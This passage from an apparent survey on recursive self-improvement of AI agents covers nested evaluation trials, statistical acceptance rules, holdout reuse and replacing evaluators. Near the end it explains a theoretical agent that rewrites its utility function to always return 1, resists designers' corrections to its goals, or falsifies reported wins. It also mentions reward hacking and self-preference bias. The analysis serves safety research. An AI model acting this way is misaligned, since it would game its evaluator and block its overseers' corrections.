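In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agent edit another part of its improver, the rule that picks the next version to edit. At first, the rule picked at random. The newest version in the archive always applied its own rule, so a rewritten rule took effect at once, without any test of whether its selections were good.

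In every run, the agents soon replaced the random choice with a variant of the upper confidence bound method, which adds a bonus to the scores of versions that have had few children. Some later rules increased exploration when progress stalled. The median test score, averaged over paper review and robot rewards, was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the hand-designed rule from the main experiments. None of these differences was significant over five runs.

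The scores fall in the order one might expect, since the agents had good ideas but combined them into complicated rules that did not work reliably from run to run. The agents also have trouble judging an edit to this rule, because the score of a version with the edit depends on that version's task agent and not on the rule's choices. A swap test could run the old and new rules from the same archive with everything else held fixed.

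### AIDE²: grading a research agent on work it did not see scored

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that addresses two of these weaknesses, the weak starting point and the unequal budgets. It works on research agents, which rewrite a given program to score better on a measurable goal. Their tasks include training machine-learning models, designing heuristics for hard combinatorial problems and improving the harnesses of other agents.

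AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on one task until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both its tokens and the cost of running its programs. It sees a public score for each attempt and finally submits one program. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The grade of a rewritten research agent, a, is

g(a) = the average private score of the programs it submits

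The private scores come from data the research agent never sees. The outer loop keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

Each grade comes from a set of nested trials. A research agent improves other programs, and g scores the programs it produces from fixed starting programs on a fixed budget, much as STOP's meta-utility does. The private scores also affected which rewrites were rejected. About a quarter of the rewrites that the outer loop graded and rejected had beaten the best agent so far on the public scores.

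In an eight-day run, the outer loop produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

The search uses the private scores to choose which rewrites to keep, so those scores serve as validation data rather than an outside test. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also ran the agents on four external benchmarks that the search had not used. "Step 47" and "step 85" refer to the fifth and seventh accepted rewrites.

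| | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, %) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

The agent from step 85 beat the starting agent on all four and at least matched the human-built agent. Its largest gain was in weather forecasting, which did not resemble any of the selection tasks. That result comes from one task and three runs per agent. On FML-Bench, its lead over the human-built agent is much smaller than the standard error of either score. Srikanth and colleagues also report less reward hacking on a separate set of tasks.

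One of the accepted changes shows why the unit of the budget matters. The starting agent put its whole history into every prompt, while the later agent used a short summary. By the end of a run, the later agent's prompts were about one-fiftieth as long on two of the benchmarks. Shorter prompts cost less, so a budget in dollars covers more attempts. A trial that gave both agents the same number of attempts would have missed this part of the gain.

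### Putting the discovered agent in charge

These results show that AIDE² found better research agents, but the human-built agent did all the rewriting, so the outer loop's improver never changed. To test whether a discovered agent would do this job better, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the ignition test. They used the agent from step 47 as the improver in three runs and the human-built agent in three others. All six runs began by rewriting the agent from step 47 and lasted 50 steps.

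The average final grade was 0.780 with the discovered agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. The average reached its final range after about 20 steps with the discovered agent and about 40 with the human-built one, but the runs varied too much for Srikanth and colleagues to claim the discovered agent was faster. They conclude only that it showed no obvious loss of ability in the new role. Liu, Feng and colleagues also call the comparison inconclusive.

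Even with more runs, this trial would have left some questions open. Its final scores are the same private grades that had selected the rewrites, so an outside test would still be needed. The grades may also have been near a ceiling, since the original eight-day run had ended at 0.778. Finally, the trial compared a discovered agent with a strong human design, so it did not test whether the accepted rewrites had made the lineage better at rewriting research agents. Comparing the agent from step 47 with the starting agent in the outer loop would test that.

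The choice of comparison also helps explain why the hyperagents' trial found a large difference and this one found none. Zhang and colleagues compared evolved improvers with one that had little more than a one-line instruction, on a task agent that scored zero. In this trial, Srikanth and colleagues compared a discovered improver with the product of two years of engineering, on an agent that the search had already improved five times.

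*MetaRSI / RSI2* compares the updated improver with the original, starting both from the same released system with the same budget and the same sealed test data. The updated improver gained 2.3 points more. According to the paper, the update made each improvement larger but did not change where the improver looked for improvements. The comparison is well designed, but it covers only one system under one budget.

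### What nested trials cost

Nested trials take a lot of compute because each level multiplies the amount needed. In STOP, suppose that testing an improver on one task takes 60 calls to the language model and the scoring function. If the current improver tests ten candidate replacements, a round of self-improvement takes 600 calls for each task in the set. Adding a level that improves the procedure for improving improvers would multiply the number of calls again.

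Based on the hyperagents' figures, a trial with five runs of each of two improvers would use roughly 220 million tokens for a modern agent. Writing an edit took about 0.33 million tokens on average, and grading 100 math solutions took 0.11 million, so a run of 50 iterations would use about 22 million.

Such a trial is practical for one important decision, but not for every edit. If a search considered 100 edits to the improver and gave each one five runs, reusing one set of runs for the old improver, the trials would take 11 billion tokens. An ordinary search of 100 iterations on paper review and robot rewards took about 84 million tokens, roughly 130 times fewer.

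For AIDE², the problem is worse because each step of a trial involves running a research agent several times on a whole set of tasks. The six runs of the ignition test totaled 300 steps, three times as many as the eight-day search, but did not settle the question. Srikanth and colleagues call the cost of a decisive test prohibitive.

AIDE² lowers costs by using a cheap language model in the inner loop and a stronger one only for the rewrites. An evaluator can also run nested trials only for a version that is about to take over as the improver, as Srikanth and colleagues did. Shortening the runs lowers costs the most, but it reintroduces short-horizon bias, which favors improvers that make quick gains.

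### Predicting an edit's value before running it

Recognizing a good edit from its text would take much less computation than testing it. In October 2026, Darzi and colleagues published a formula intended to do this. A text-embedding model turns each proposed edit into 1,536 numbers, and a random projection reduces these to eight. The formula is a weighted sum of those eight numbers and the score of the agent being edited. To set the weights, Darzi and colleagues tested 96 edits, running each edited agent four times on 16 tasks. During the search, the formula ranks eight proposals at a time, and only the top one is tested.

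The predictions are better than chance but not accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34 on edits left out of the fitting, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, picking the top-ranked of eight edits gains about 0.26 to 0.48 standard deviations over a random pick, compared with 1.42 for a perfect ranking.

The first step of each search is a clean test of whether the text of an edit carries any information, because all eight proposals edit the same agent. In all four combinations of language model and benchmark, the edits the formula picked produced agents that scored higher than those produced by the first proposal, by an average of 1.7 to 3.0 points. But fitting the formula required testing 96 edits, which used 66% to 72% of all the evaluations in a run.

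The formula also estimates the edited agent's task score, which is the wrong quantity for judging an improver. The agent in these experiments is a prompt and a loop that writes a solution, runs the tests and tries once more. It contains no improver, so every edit is a first-order change. Predicting V in the same way would require 96 second-order edits, each with a nested trial. At 22 million tokens a run, running each trial once would take about 2.1 billion tokens, and random variation in the results would make the labels noisy.

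Even with such data, the text of a second-order edit may not predict its effect well. Deleting "without degrading the other" from an acceptance rule removes only four words, so an embedding might place the edit close to a harmless rewording. But its effect would depend on how many harmful candidates the proposer later generates, and the edit's text does not include that information. A predictor would probably also need the rest of the improver as input, and perhaps a record of the edits the improver has accepted so far.

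## How many runs a claim needs, and what repeated testing does to the evidence

Nested trials take so much compute that evaluators usually run only a few, then test each trial's product on many tasks. Having so many tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because the proposer's luck in a trial affects every test of that trial's product.

Suppose an evaluator makes R runs of an improver and tests each product on m episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one task. If the results are independent apart from the luck that a run's episodes share, the variance of the average score is

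B/R + W/(R·m)

where B is the variance between runs and W is the variance between episodes with the same product. More testing reduces only the second term. For example, let the products of different runs vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, and let single pass-or-fail episodes have a standard deviation of 50. Three runs with 100 episodes each give a standard error of 9.1 points. Testing each product on 1,000 episodes lowers it only to 8.7, while 30 runs with 10 episodes each would give 4.0.

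### A robot agent that rewrites its own method

Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, had to deal with this problem when they tested a second-order change to an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. They graded the agent on six levels that Zhou and colleagues had proposed for self-improving robots:

| Level | What the robot changes and keeps on its own | Where it has to show a gain |
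|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | – |
| L1 | Its task part | On the same task |
| L2 | Its task part and its improver | On the same task |
| L3 | Its task part | Across tasks |
| L4 | Its task part and its improver | Across tasks |
| L5 | Its task part and its improver | Across tasks, with an independent evaluator confirming that each new improver produces better systems than the last |

A task counts as different only if it needs a different sequence of skills. Moving the objects around doesn't make a new task.

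The arm picks up and rearranges objects on a table. A language model controls it through nine basic tools, and the model never changes. The agent can edit only two lists in its harness. One contains rules about how to act, which may not include numbers, and the other contains facts about the robot's body, each of which must cite the measurement it came from. A proposer reads the agent's failed episodes and rewrites both lists. A fixed gate checks that the text follows these restrictions, and the checker then compares the old and new versions on 24 validation tasks, with three attempts at each.

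Yang and Xu kept two outside tests, the evaluator and the final set, which the improver could neither read nor edit. Each test has 33 tasks with skill sequences that do not occur in training, and the agent attempts each task three times, for 99 episodes per test. Yang and Xu also protected the gate, the acceptance rule, the models and a limit of 14 language model requests per task. Without that limit, the starting agent solved 47 of 51 pilot tasks, which left little to improve.

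Three identical runs of the starting agent, made beforehand to measure noise, passed 30, 30 and 31 of the 51 pilot tasks, but 20 tasks had different outcomes from run to run.

The first-order edits worked well enough to meet the standard for L3. The starting agent passed 42 of the evaluator's 99 episodes, and the versions that five improvement runs produced passed 18 to 42 more, mainly by packing the same robot movements into fewer requests.

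To test L4, Yang and Xu made part of the improver editable, namely the method text that the proposer follows to analyse failures and write rules. An outer loop uses the language model to rewrite this text, makes two short improvement runs with the new method, and tests the product of each run on another 24 tasks, with three attempts per task. This gives 144 episodes for each method. The outer loop keeps a rewrite if its products pass at least four more episodes than the current method's products, the confidence interval for the gain excludes zero, and the new products are no less safe. An episode is unsafe if the arm or gripper touches the table.

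In the first attempt, the loop rejected all three rewrites. The original method's products passed 117 episodes, and the rewrites' products passed 110 to 112 and touched the table one to three times. Each rewrite had filled the method text with operating instructions for this robot, such as how high to hover and how to lift. That advice belongs in the rules that the method is supposed to help write. Yang and Xu suggest this happened because the tasks used to score the rewrites needed the same skills as the training tasks, so advice about this robot was the easiest way to do well.

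Before the second attempt, they added a gate that rejects any method text naming the robot's tools, body parts, objects or motions. They count the gate as their own design work, not as self-improvement. The new rewrites passed 84, 112 and 101 episodes, compared with 83 for the original method, and the loop kept the second rewrite. Its instructions to the proposer are to group failures by the requests they waste, fix the largest recurring cause first, and name the failure each rule removes. The rewrite also contains some advice on how to act, such as choosing where to put objects before moving them. The gate lets this through because it checks only the words, not their meaning.

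The promoted method's lead of 29 passes is weaker evidence than its 90% interval of 19 to 40 suggests. The original method, with nearly the same wording, had reached 117 passes in the first attempt. It fell to 83 in the second mainly because one of its two runs produced an agent that passed only 27 of 72 episodes.

### What three runs per method can establish

After the promotion, Yang and Xu fixed the design and criteria of a further comparison before running it. They ran each method three new times from the starting agent and scored what each run produced on both outside tests. The table gives passes out of 99.

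| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, evaluator | 42 | 82 | 42 | 166 |
| Promoted method, evaluator | 79 | 84 | 66 | 229 |
| Original method, final set | 33 | 72 | 33 | 138 |
| Promoted method, final set | 81 | 75 | 58 | 214 |

On the evaluator, the promoted method gained 63 passes, with a 90% interval of 40 to 86. This interval comes from resampling the tasks with the six agents held fixed. It shows that the promoted method's three agents beat the other three on tasks of this kind, but not that the method would do better in another three runs.

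A permutation test uses the runs as its units. If the two methods were equally good, any three of the six scores could have come from the promoted method. There are 20 ways to choose three scores out of six, and only three of them give a total of at least 229:

- 84 + 82 + 79 = 245
- 84 + 82 + 66 = 232
- 84 + 79 + 66 = 229, the actual result

Three of the 20 choices do at least as well as the actual result, so p = 3/20 = 0.15. On the final set, two of the 20 do, so p = 0.10. The average gain on the evaluator is 21 passes per run, with a standard error of about 5 passes if we resample tasks, but about 14 if we use the spread between runs.

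With three runs per method, the p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one. The AIDE² ignition test had three runs per method, so it had the same limit. The hyperagents' swap test had five runs on each side, and all five transferred meta agents beat all five initial ones, so the same calculation gives a p-value of 1/252, or 0.004.

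The robot result is still encouraging, since all three runs of the promoted method improved the agent and only one run of the original method did. Yang and Xu fairly describe the result as one promoted step, and say their runs don't establish whether the promoted method is better than the original.

Yang and Xu had also decided in advance to claim L5 only if the promoted method's products had no more unsafe episodes than the original method's. The promoted method had two and the original had none, so they did not claim L5. Two episodes are weak evidence of a real difference. If the methods were equally safe and the episodes were independent, both would fall on the promoted method's side a quarter of the time. Both came from a single agent, so they may not have been independent. The original method's agents also ran out of requests more often, which gave them fewer chances to do anything unsafe.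 The criterion was still useful because Yang and Xu applied it as written instead of explaining the episodes away.

The contacts also had a physical cause that more runs would not have removed. Part of one finger hangs 12 mm below the gripper's tip, and the tools report only the position of the tip. Across all of Yang and Xu's experiments, seven episodes on the outside tests were unsafe, all with improved agents and all because of this part. The agent could not learn the clearance it needed, because every fact had to cite a tool's measurement. Yang and Xu conclude that the software that moves the arm should enforce the clearance.

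### Repeating a lenient test

So far the question has been whether one edit helped. A self-improving agent makes this decision again and again, and the errors add up.

For first-order edits, the robot's acceptance rule asks for at least three more passes out of 72 and no more unsafe episodes. An episode changes its outcome between identical runs with a probability of about 0.26, so the difference between two equally good versions has a standard deviation of about √(72 × 0.26) = 4.3 passes. A lead of three is therefore common, and Yang and Xu calculate that a useless candidate gets one about 28% of the time. If ten independent candidates are all useless, the chance of accepting at least one is

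1 − 0.72¹⁰ = 0.96

By the same approximation, a candidate that truly loses three passes on average would still gain three about 10% of the time.

Yang and Xu deliberately chose a lenient acceptance rule. They use it only to decide what the agent keeps, and base their claims on the outside tests. This is sensible for first-order edits in a simulator, where keeping a useless rule does little damage. It is riskier for second-order edits, because a bad one continues to do harm in every later round.

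Repeated testing also tends to inflate the winner's score. If ten candidates are as good as the current version and each measured difference has a standard deviation of 4.3 passes, the best-scoring one will appear to lead by an average of 6.7 passes. In the robot study, the promoted method led by 20 percentage points when the loop selected it, and by 21 and 26 points in the fresh runs, which are free of this bias. The lead did not shrink, but three runs are too few to measure it well.

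The same bias affects safety records. The checker rejects versions with more unsafe validation episodes, so the versions it keeps tend to look safer on validation than they are.

### How a held-out set wears out

Fresh tasks are scarce, so most systems reuse the same ones. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on evolving harnesses, points out that this reuse is adaptive, because each round's candidates depend on results from the same tasks in earlier rounds. The candidates can then fit the quirks of those tasks even if the proposer never sees the tasks directly, because the scores alone carry enough information.

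In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect with data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 to hold out, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. An analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, although it could only be 50% on fresh data.

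In this experiment the analyst used the held-out set to choose the attributes, but seeing only overall scores can be enough to overfit it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this for machine-learning competitions. A contestant submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. Each kept submission agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61%, even though the contestant has learned nothing about the problem. The error in the score grows roughly as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of labels.

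A held-out set stays reliable for longer if each submission reveals less about it. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Only a limited number of such improvements can occur, so the contestant can learn little even from a very large number of submissions. The worst-case error then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root. *Climbing a shaky ladder* describes a randomized version with a better guarantee.

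Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training result. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget is gone, the method stops returning results.

Reusing validation data does not always do much harm. Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions and found that the public ranking had hardly overfitted. They suggest that contestants who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their old one are in effect following the Ladder. This does not apply to an agent that reads a detailed log of every validation task after every round.

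People can also weaken a test as evidence by using its results to make design choices. Yang and Xu redesigned their improvement procedure twice after seeing results on the outside tests, although the robot's improver never read those tests. They therefore treat the later runs, which used a frozen procedure, as their cleanest evidence.

For self-improving agents, *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* proposes a method called REUSE, which tells the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any. The candidates in a given round can then depend on the evaluation tasks only through the earlier decisions. REUSE counts all the possible sequences of decisions and divides a total risk α among them. If each round has K candidates, then in round t, after p earlier acceptances, each candidate gets

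δ = α / [ t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1) ]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds in which the agent accepted something. With α = 0.05 and eight candidates a round, a candidate in round 10 after two acceptances gets about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Such a strict test needs a lot of data. If the old and new versions give different results on 10% of tasks, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is about 4.5 points with 2,000 tasks. With 500 tasks it is about 9 points, so the new version has to do better on almost all of the 50 tasks where the two differ.

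In experiments with 30 repetitions at each of two evaluation-set sizes, REUSE made no false acceptances, and the final systems were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative. This is a good result, but the systems were classifiers scored automatically on 2,000 or 10,000 examples in every round, and few coding benchmarks are that large.

### Statistical Gödel Machines

In place of the Gödel machine's proof, *Statistical Gödel Machines* requires statistical evidence that a change improves a stated score, and limits the risk of error over the agent's whole sequence of edits. In the revised text of September 2026, Wu and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

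1. The proposer generates candidates and may screen them on development data.
2. The system selects one candidate and freezes it, together with the current version, the scoring rule and the statistical test.
3. Before looking at any new results, it reserves a share of the total risk, αₖ, for this attempt. Here k counts every confirmation test so far, including those that failed.
4. It compares the two versions on newly sampled data, and adopts the candidate only if the test passes at level αₖ.
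5. It records the outcome and continues from whichever version it kept. It never refunds the risk it has spent.

Separating proposal from confirmation deals with the winner's inflated score, because the data that selected the candidate do not count towards its approval.

Suppose that, whatever happened in earlier tests, the kth test has a probability of at most αₖ of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version. If the αₖ sum to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is at most δ, even if the tests are not independent. If the scoring rule also stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ, all accepted edits raise the true score.

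One of the tests Wu and colleagues use works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. After each comparison, the system multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where X is the candidate's score minus the current version's, between −1 and 1, and λ is the fraction of the stake it bets. If the candidate is no better, the stake cannot be expected to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The system can therefore check the stake at any time and stop as soon as it reaches 1/α. At α = 0.05, this target is 20. If the k-th test uses α = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the target for the tenth test is 2,200.

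The guarantee holds only if the candidate is frozen before the system draws the new data, and the data are representative of whatever the claim is about. The agent must also be unable to change the evaluator, the test, access to the confirmation data or the record of spent risk. Wu and colleagues call these the protected verification layer. The agent can edit itself but not this layer, so it has less freedom than a Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own checker.

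The claim must also match what the agent adopts. Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it. The system can certify a model by comparing two models on sampled examples, but to certify a training procedure it has to run both procedures afresh for each comparison. Similarly, thousands of test episodes can certify that an agent is better than its predecessor, but certifying the improver that produced it requires repeated runs of the improver.

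### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues first tested their method on numerical integration, where each edit changed how finely a program divided an interval. They simulated 2,000 sequences of 40 rounds. At the looser of two accuracy settings, a rule that accepted any candidate with a positive result on eight screening tasks accepted at least one bad candidate in 76.5% of the sequences. The full procedure accepted none and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used nearly nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which ran the confirmation test at a level of 0.05 every time with no overall budget, also accepted no bad candidates and used fewer comparisons than the full procedure. At the stricter accuracy setting, even the screening rule accepted no bad candidates.

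In a second set of simulations, the overall budget did reduce the share of sequences with a bad acceptance, from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%. However, nearly all the bad acceptances it prevented were of edits with no effect. It also rejected more good edits, which lowered the final scores in all four settings.

The last experiment trained an image classifier. The first proposed change lowered the learning rate and continued training. On 25,000 paired draws from the confirmation images, the new model alone was right 3,941 times and the old model alone 954 times, so the system adopted the new model. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on development data, but in confirmation it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept the current model. On a separate set of images, the adopted model scored 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%.

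This shows that the procedure can accept a large improvement, continue from it and reject a doubtful one. Two decisions are too few to show how often the procedure makes mistakes over a long sequence, and the simpler rule would have made the same two decisions. Both edits were first-order changes. Wu and colleagues now treat an earlier 40-round run, which had adopted two changes, as exploratory because its records do not establish that the tests were valid.

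### Spending a risk budget on whole runs

Certifying second-order edits takes a very large number of runs when a risk budget is combined with run-level evidence. Suppose the total risk is 0.05 and the k-th test gets 0.05 × 6/(π²k²), one of the schedules that Wu and colleagues discuss. These shares never add up to more than 0.05, however many tests the agent performs. Suppose also that each test is a permutation test with r runs for each of the old and new improvers. Its smallest possible p-value is then 1 divided by the number of ways to choose r runs out of 2r.

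| Test | Risk allowed | Fewest runs per improver | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.030 | 4 | 0.014 |
| 2nd | 0.0076 | 5 | 0.0040 |
| 5th | 0.0012 | 6 | 0.0011 |
| 10th | 0.00030 | 7 | 0.00029 |
| 20th | 0.000076 | 9 | 0.000021 |

With three runs per method, the robot study could not pass even the first test. The tenth test needs at least seven runs of each improver, or 14 in total. At the estimated 22 million tokens per run for hyperagents, these would use about 310 million tokens.

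Seven runs are enough only if every run of the new improver beats every run of the old one. With normally distributed scores and averages three standard deviations apart, which is a very large difference, this happens about 65% of the time.

If the designers know that they will run only ten tests, they can use a significance threshold of 0.005 for each, and five runs per improver could be enough. A t-test can produce small p-values from fewer runs, but it assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed. The robot's scores do not look normal, because a run that finds no acceptable edit stays at exactly 42 and most successful runs end near 80. The permutation test instead assumes that a useless edit leaves the whole distribution of run scores unchanged, not just the average.

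Testing fewer edits saves the most. A system can discard most candidates with screening that takes little compute, then use its risk budget only on those it would seriously consider adopting as its next improver.

### The price of strictness

A rule that rejects everything never accepts a bad edit, so a rule's error rate means little without the share of good edits it accepts. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, where the largest possible gain was 0.10, the procedure with an overall budget accepted an average of 0.32 good edits per sequence. The simpler rule accepted 1.30 and ended with about four times the total gain.

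Part of the problem was the choice of test. A candidate with a true gain of 0.10 passed the betting test 28.7% of the time at a level of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the level the budget allowed for the tenth test. The best possible test with the same 512 observations would have passed it 14.6% of the time at that level, so most edits with a gain of that size would still fail without more data.

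Strict testing can eventually stop an agent from improving. Wu and colleagues prove that if the risk budget is finite and the evidence from each test is limited in a certain way, the agent will accept only finitely many edits, however many good ones its proposer finds. In the permutation example, with seven runs per improver, no edit can pass from the eleventh test onward, because the allowed risk is then below the smallest possible p-value. To keep improving, an agent has to collect more evidence for later edits.

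Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, find a different ceiling for a rule that protects tasks the agent already solves. Their rule allows the average score on these tasks to change by up to δ in either direction, and assumes a loss of the full δ. The gain on failed tasks has to make up for this loss and for measurement error, but the agent has fewer failed tasks left as it improves. With pass-or-fail tasks, a δ of 5 points and a total measurement error of 6 points, the rule cannot approve any change once the agent solves about 90% of its tasks. Measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the full δ, raises the ceiling.

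An agent can stop changing either because its checker is too strict or because its proposer no longer produces good edits. To distinguish these cases, Cai and colleagues suggest collecting additional data to estimate how often the proposer still produces edits that should pass. If it often does, the agent needs better evidence or a less wasteful rule, and rewriting the proposer would not help.

The robot study illustrates a drawback of strict checks. Two of the original method's three fresh runs ended with the unimproved starting agent. In one of them, the checker rejected both candidates because of unsafe validation episodes. Part of the promoted method's lead may therefore come from a strict rule penalizing a few chance contacts, rather than from worse proposals by the original method. Still, a looser rule would have been hard to justify on a real robot, where a collision can damage the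 arm.

The acceptance rule should be stricter when a wrong acceptance can do more harm. Even small losses can accumulate if the rule allows them. If each edit may lower the score by half a point, 20 edits may lower it by 10 points. Wu and colleagues note that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this gradual decline in 2021 for updates to medical prediction software.

### Only the stated objective

Statistical guarantees cover only the quantity that the test measures. In the robot study, the test measured success within 14 requests. The improved agents were much better at this, but they also touched the table, which only a separate safety criterion detected. A smaller p-value for the gain in passes would have provided no information about the contacts.

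An agent also optimizes for the setting in which its changes are tested, so an improvement may not carry over to other settings. When Yang and Xu gave the rules and facts from one successful run to a different language model, that model passed 13 of 99 episodes, compared with 21 using the starting harness. Similarly, the certificate for Wu and colleagues' image classifier applies to one pool of 49,968 images. They drew new random samples from that pool for each test, which makes the test valid for the pool, but an agent that used the test for long enough could improve on those images without improving on others.

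The robot study also tested its improvers over only two rounds from a fresh start, so its result does not extend to twenty rounds or to an agent that has already changed a lot.

Finally, the objective has to stay the same. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any edit to the scoring rule or the verification layer, because a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorize a new rule.

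## Replacing the evaluator itself

An agent can have good reasons to change its scoring rule. A coding agent's test suite may miss a common kind of bug, or a writing agent may have learned to please its reviewer so well that every draft passes. An agent that never replaces such an evaluator stops getting useful feedback.

When the evaluator changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Suppose a coding agent's patches pass 60 of 100 reviews. A stricter reviewer then replaces the first, and patches from the agent's edited successor pass 50 of 100. The successor may still be the better agent, because the original might have passed only 40 under the new reviewer. Having the new reviewer score both agents makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't show that the new reviewer is better than the old one.

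### Who should judge the new evaluator?

Suppose an old and a new evaluator each accept or reject the same 100 patches, and they agree on 70. We can score each evaluator by how many of its verdicts match a judge's.

| Judge | Old evaluator's score | New evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Old evaluator | 100 | 70 |
| New evaluator | 70 | 100 |
| Human labels | 70 | 80 |

Each evaluator ranks itself first. This would happen with any two evaluators that disagree, so comparing their verdicts on more patches would not show which is better. In this example, the evaluators agree on 70 patches, and human labels match their shared verdict on 60 of them. On the 30 where they disagree, the new evaluator is right on 20 and the old one on 10. People only need to label those 30 patches to find out which evaluator is better, but they would also have to label some of the other 70 to measure how good either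 one is.

A new evaluator can't be trusted to judge whether it should replace the old one, because a checker that accepts everything would approve itself. The old evaluator is also unreliable, because it counts every correction of its own mistakes as an error. The theorem prover Milawa could let each checker approve the next only because the new checkers never accepted a formula that the original could not have proved.

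The remaining choice is to compare the changed evaluator against a third standard, or anchor, which is a fixed set of trusted labels. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) lists several systems that revise their evaluators using an outside signal. JarvisEvo calibrates an image-editing evaluator against human scores before using it to train the editor. MagicGUI-RMS retrains its evaluator on cases where it disagrees with a general-purpose one. This takes less human work but can pass on the general-purpose evaluator's mistakes.

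### Why an agent that judges by its present goals keeps them

The choice of judge also matters for an idealized agent that can change its own goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses the utility function its next version will use. A utility function gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and each later step is discounted by a further factor of γ.

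Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a command that makes its utility function always return 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it values the future:

- Hedonistic value = E_present[ Σ γ^(k−t) u_(k+1)(h_k) ]
- Ignorant value = E_present[ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k) ]
- Realistic value = E_actual[ Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k) ]

Here t is the present step, h_k is everything that has happened up to step k, and each sum runs over all steps from t onward. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use the present one, u_t. E_present is an expectation calculated as if the present policy will choose all later actions, whatever the agent changes. E_actual accounts for how the modified agent will behave.

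Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent earns 0.6 a step by playing good chess. After the command it would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 by the original standard. If it can issue the command without giving up its current move, the values are:

| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Makes it always return 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

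The hedonistic agent uses the command, because no other utility function could give it more than the 1 it would then get at every step. The ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal, because it predicts that its next version would play badly and judges that outcome by its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent adopts only policies that still choose the best actions according to the agent's original utility function. If a new policy acted worse in some situation that could arise, the agent would expect less utility from adopting it than from keeping its current policy. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. In 2012, Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, which left open whether others might make harmful changes.

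The theorem assumes the agent starts with an optimal policy and knows what each modification will do, and no current coding agent meets either condition. It also assumes the agent's beliefs and utility functions do not depend on the modifications. The theorem does not cover the information the utility function receives, so a realistic agent might still alter the chess program to report false wins.

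A more serious objection is that the original utility function may be wrong. If its designers try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist, because the correction makes things worse by the mistaken standard. Everitt and colleagues accept this objection and add that an agent designed to learn its goals gradually may prefer to stop learning. Judging changes by the present standard therefore blocks corrections as well as corruption. An anchor that people control can allow corrections, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

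### Models that train on their own verdicts

Some training methods let the evaluator change with no fixed standard to check it against. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced self-rewarding language models, in which the same model writes answers, grades them and then trains on its own grades. Each round of training therefore changes both how the model answers and how it grades. Meta-rewarding, also from 2024, has the model judge its own judgments too, so that it can also train its grading.

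Training a model on its own grades is meant to improve its judgment along with its writing, but it can strengthen a mistaken preference, such as one for long answers. Having the model also judge its own grades doesn't reliably solve this, because it may make the same mistake when writing answers, grading them and judging the grades.

Later research found that language models often favor their own text, a bias called self-preference. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) summarizes findings that this bias increases with a model's ability to recognize its own writing and persists even when the model's own answer is worse. An evaluator that gets better at recognizing its own style could therefore become a worse judge of its own work.

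### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces an evaluator

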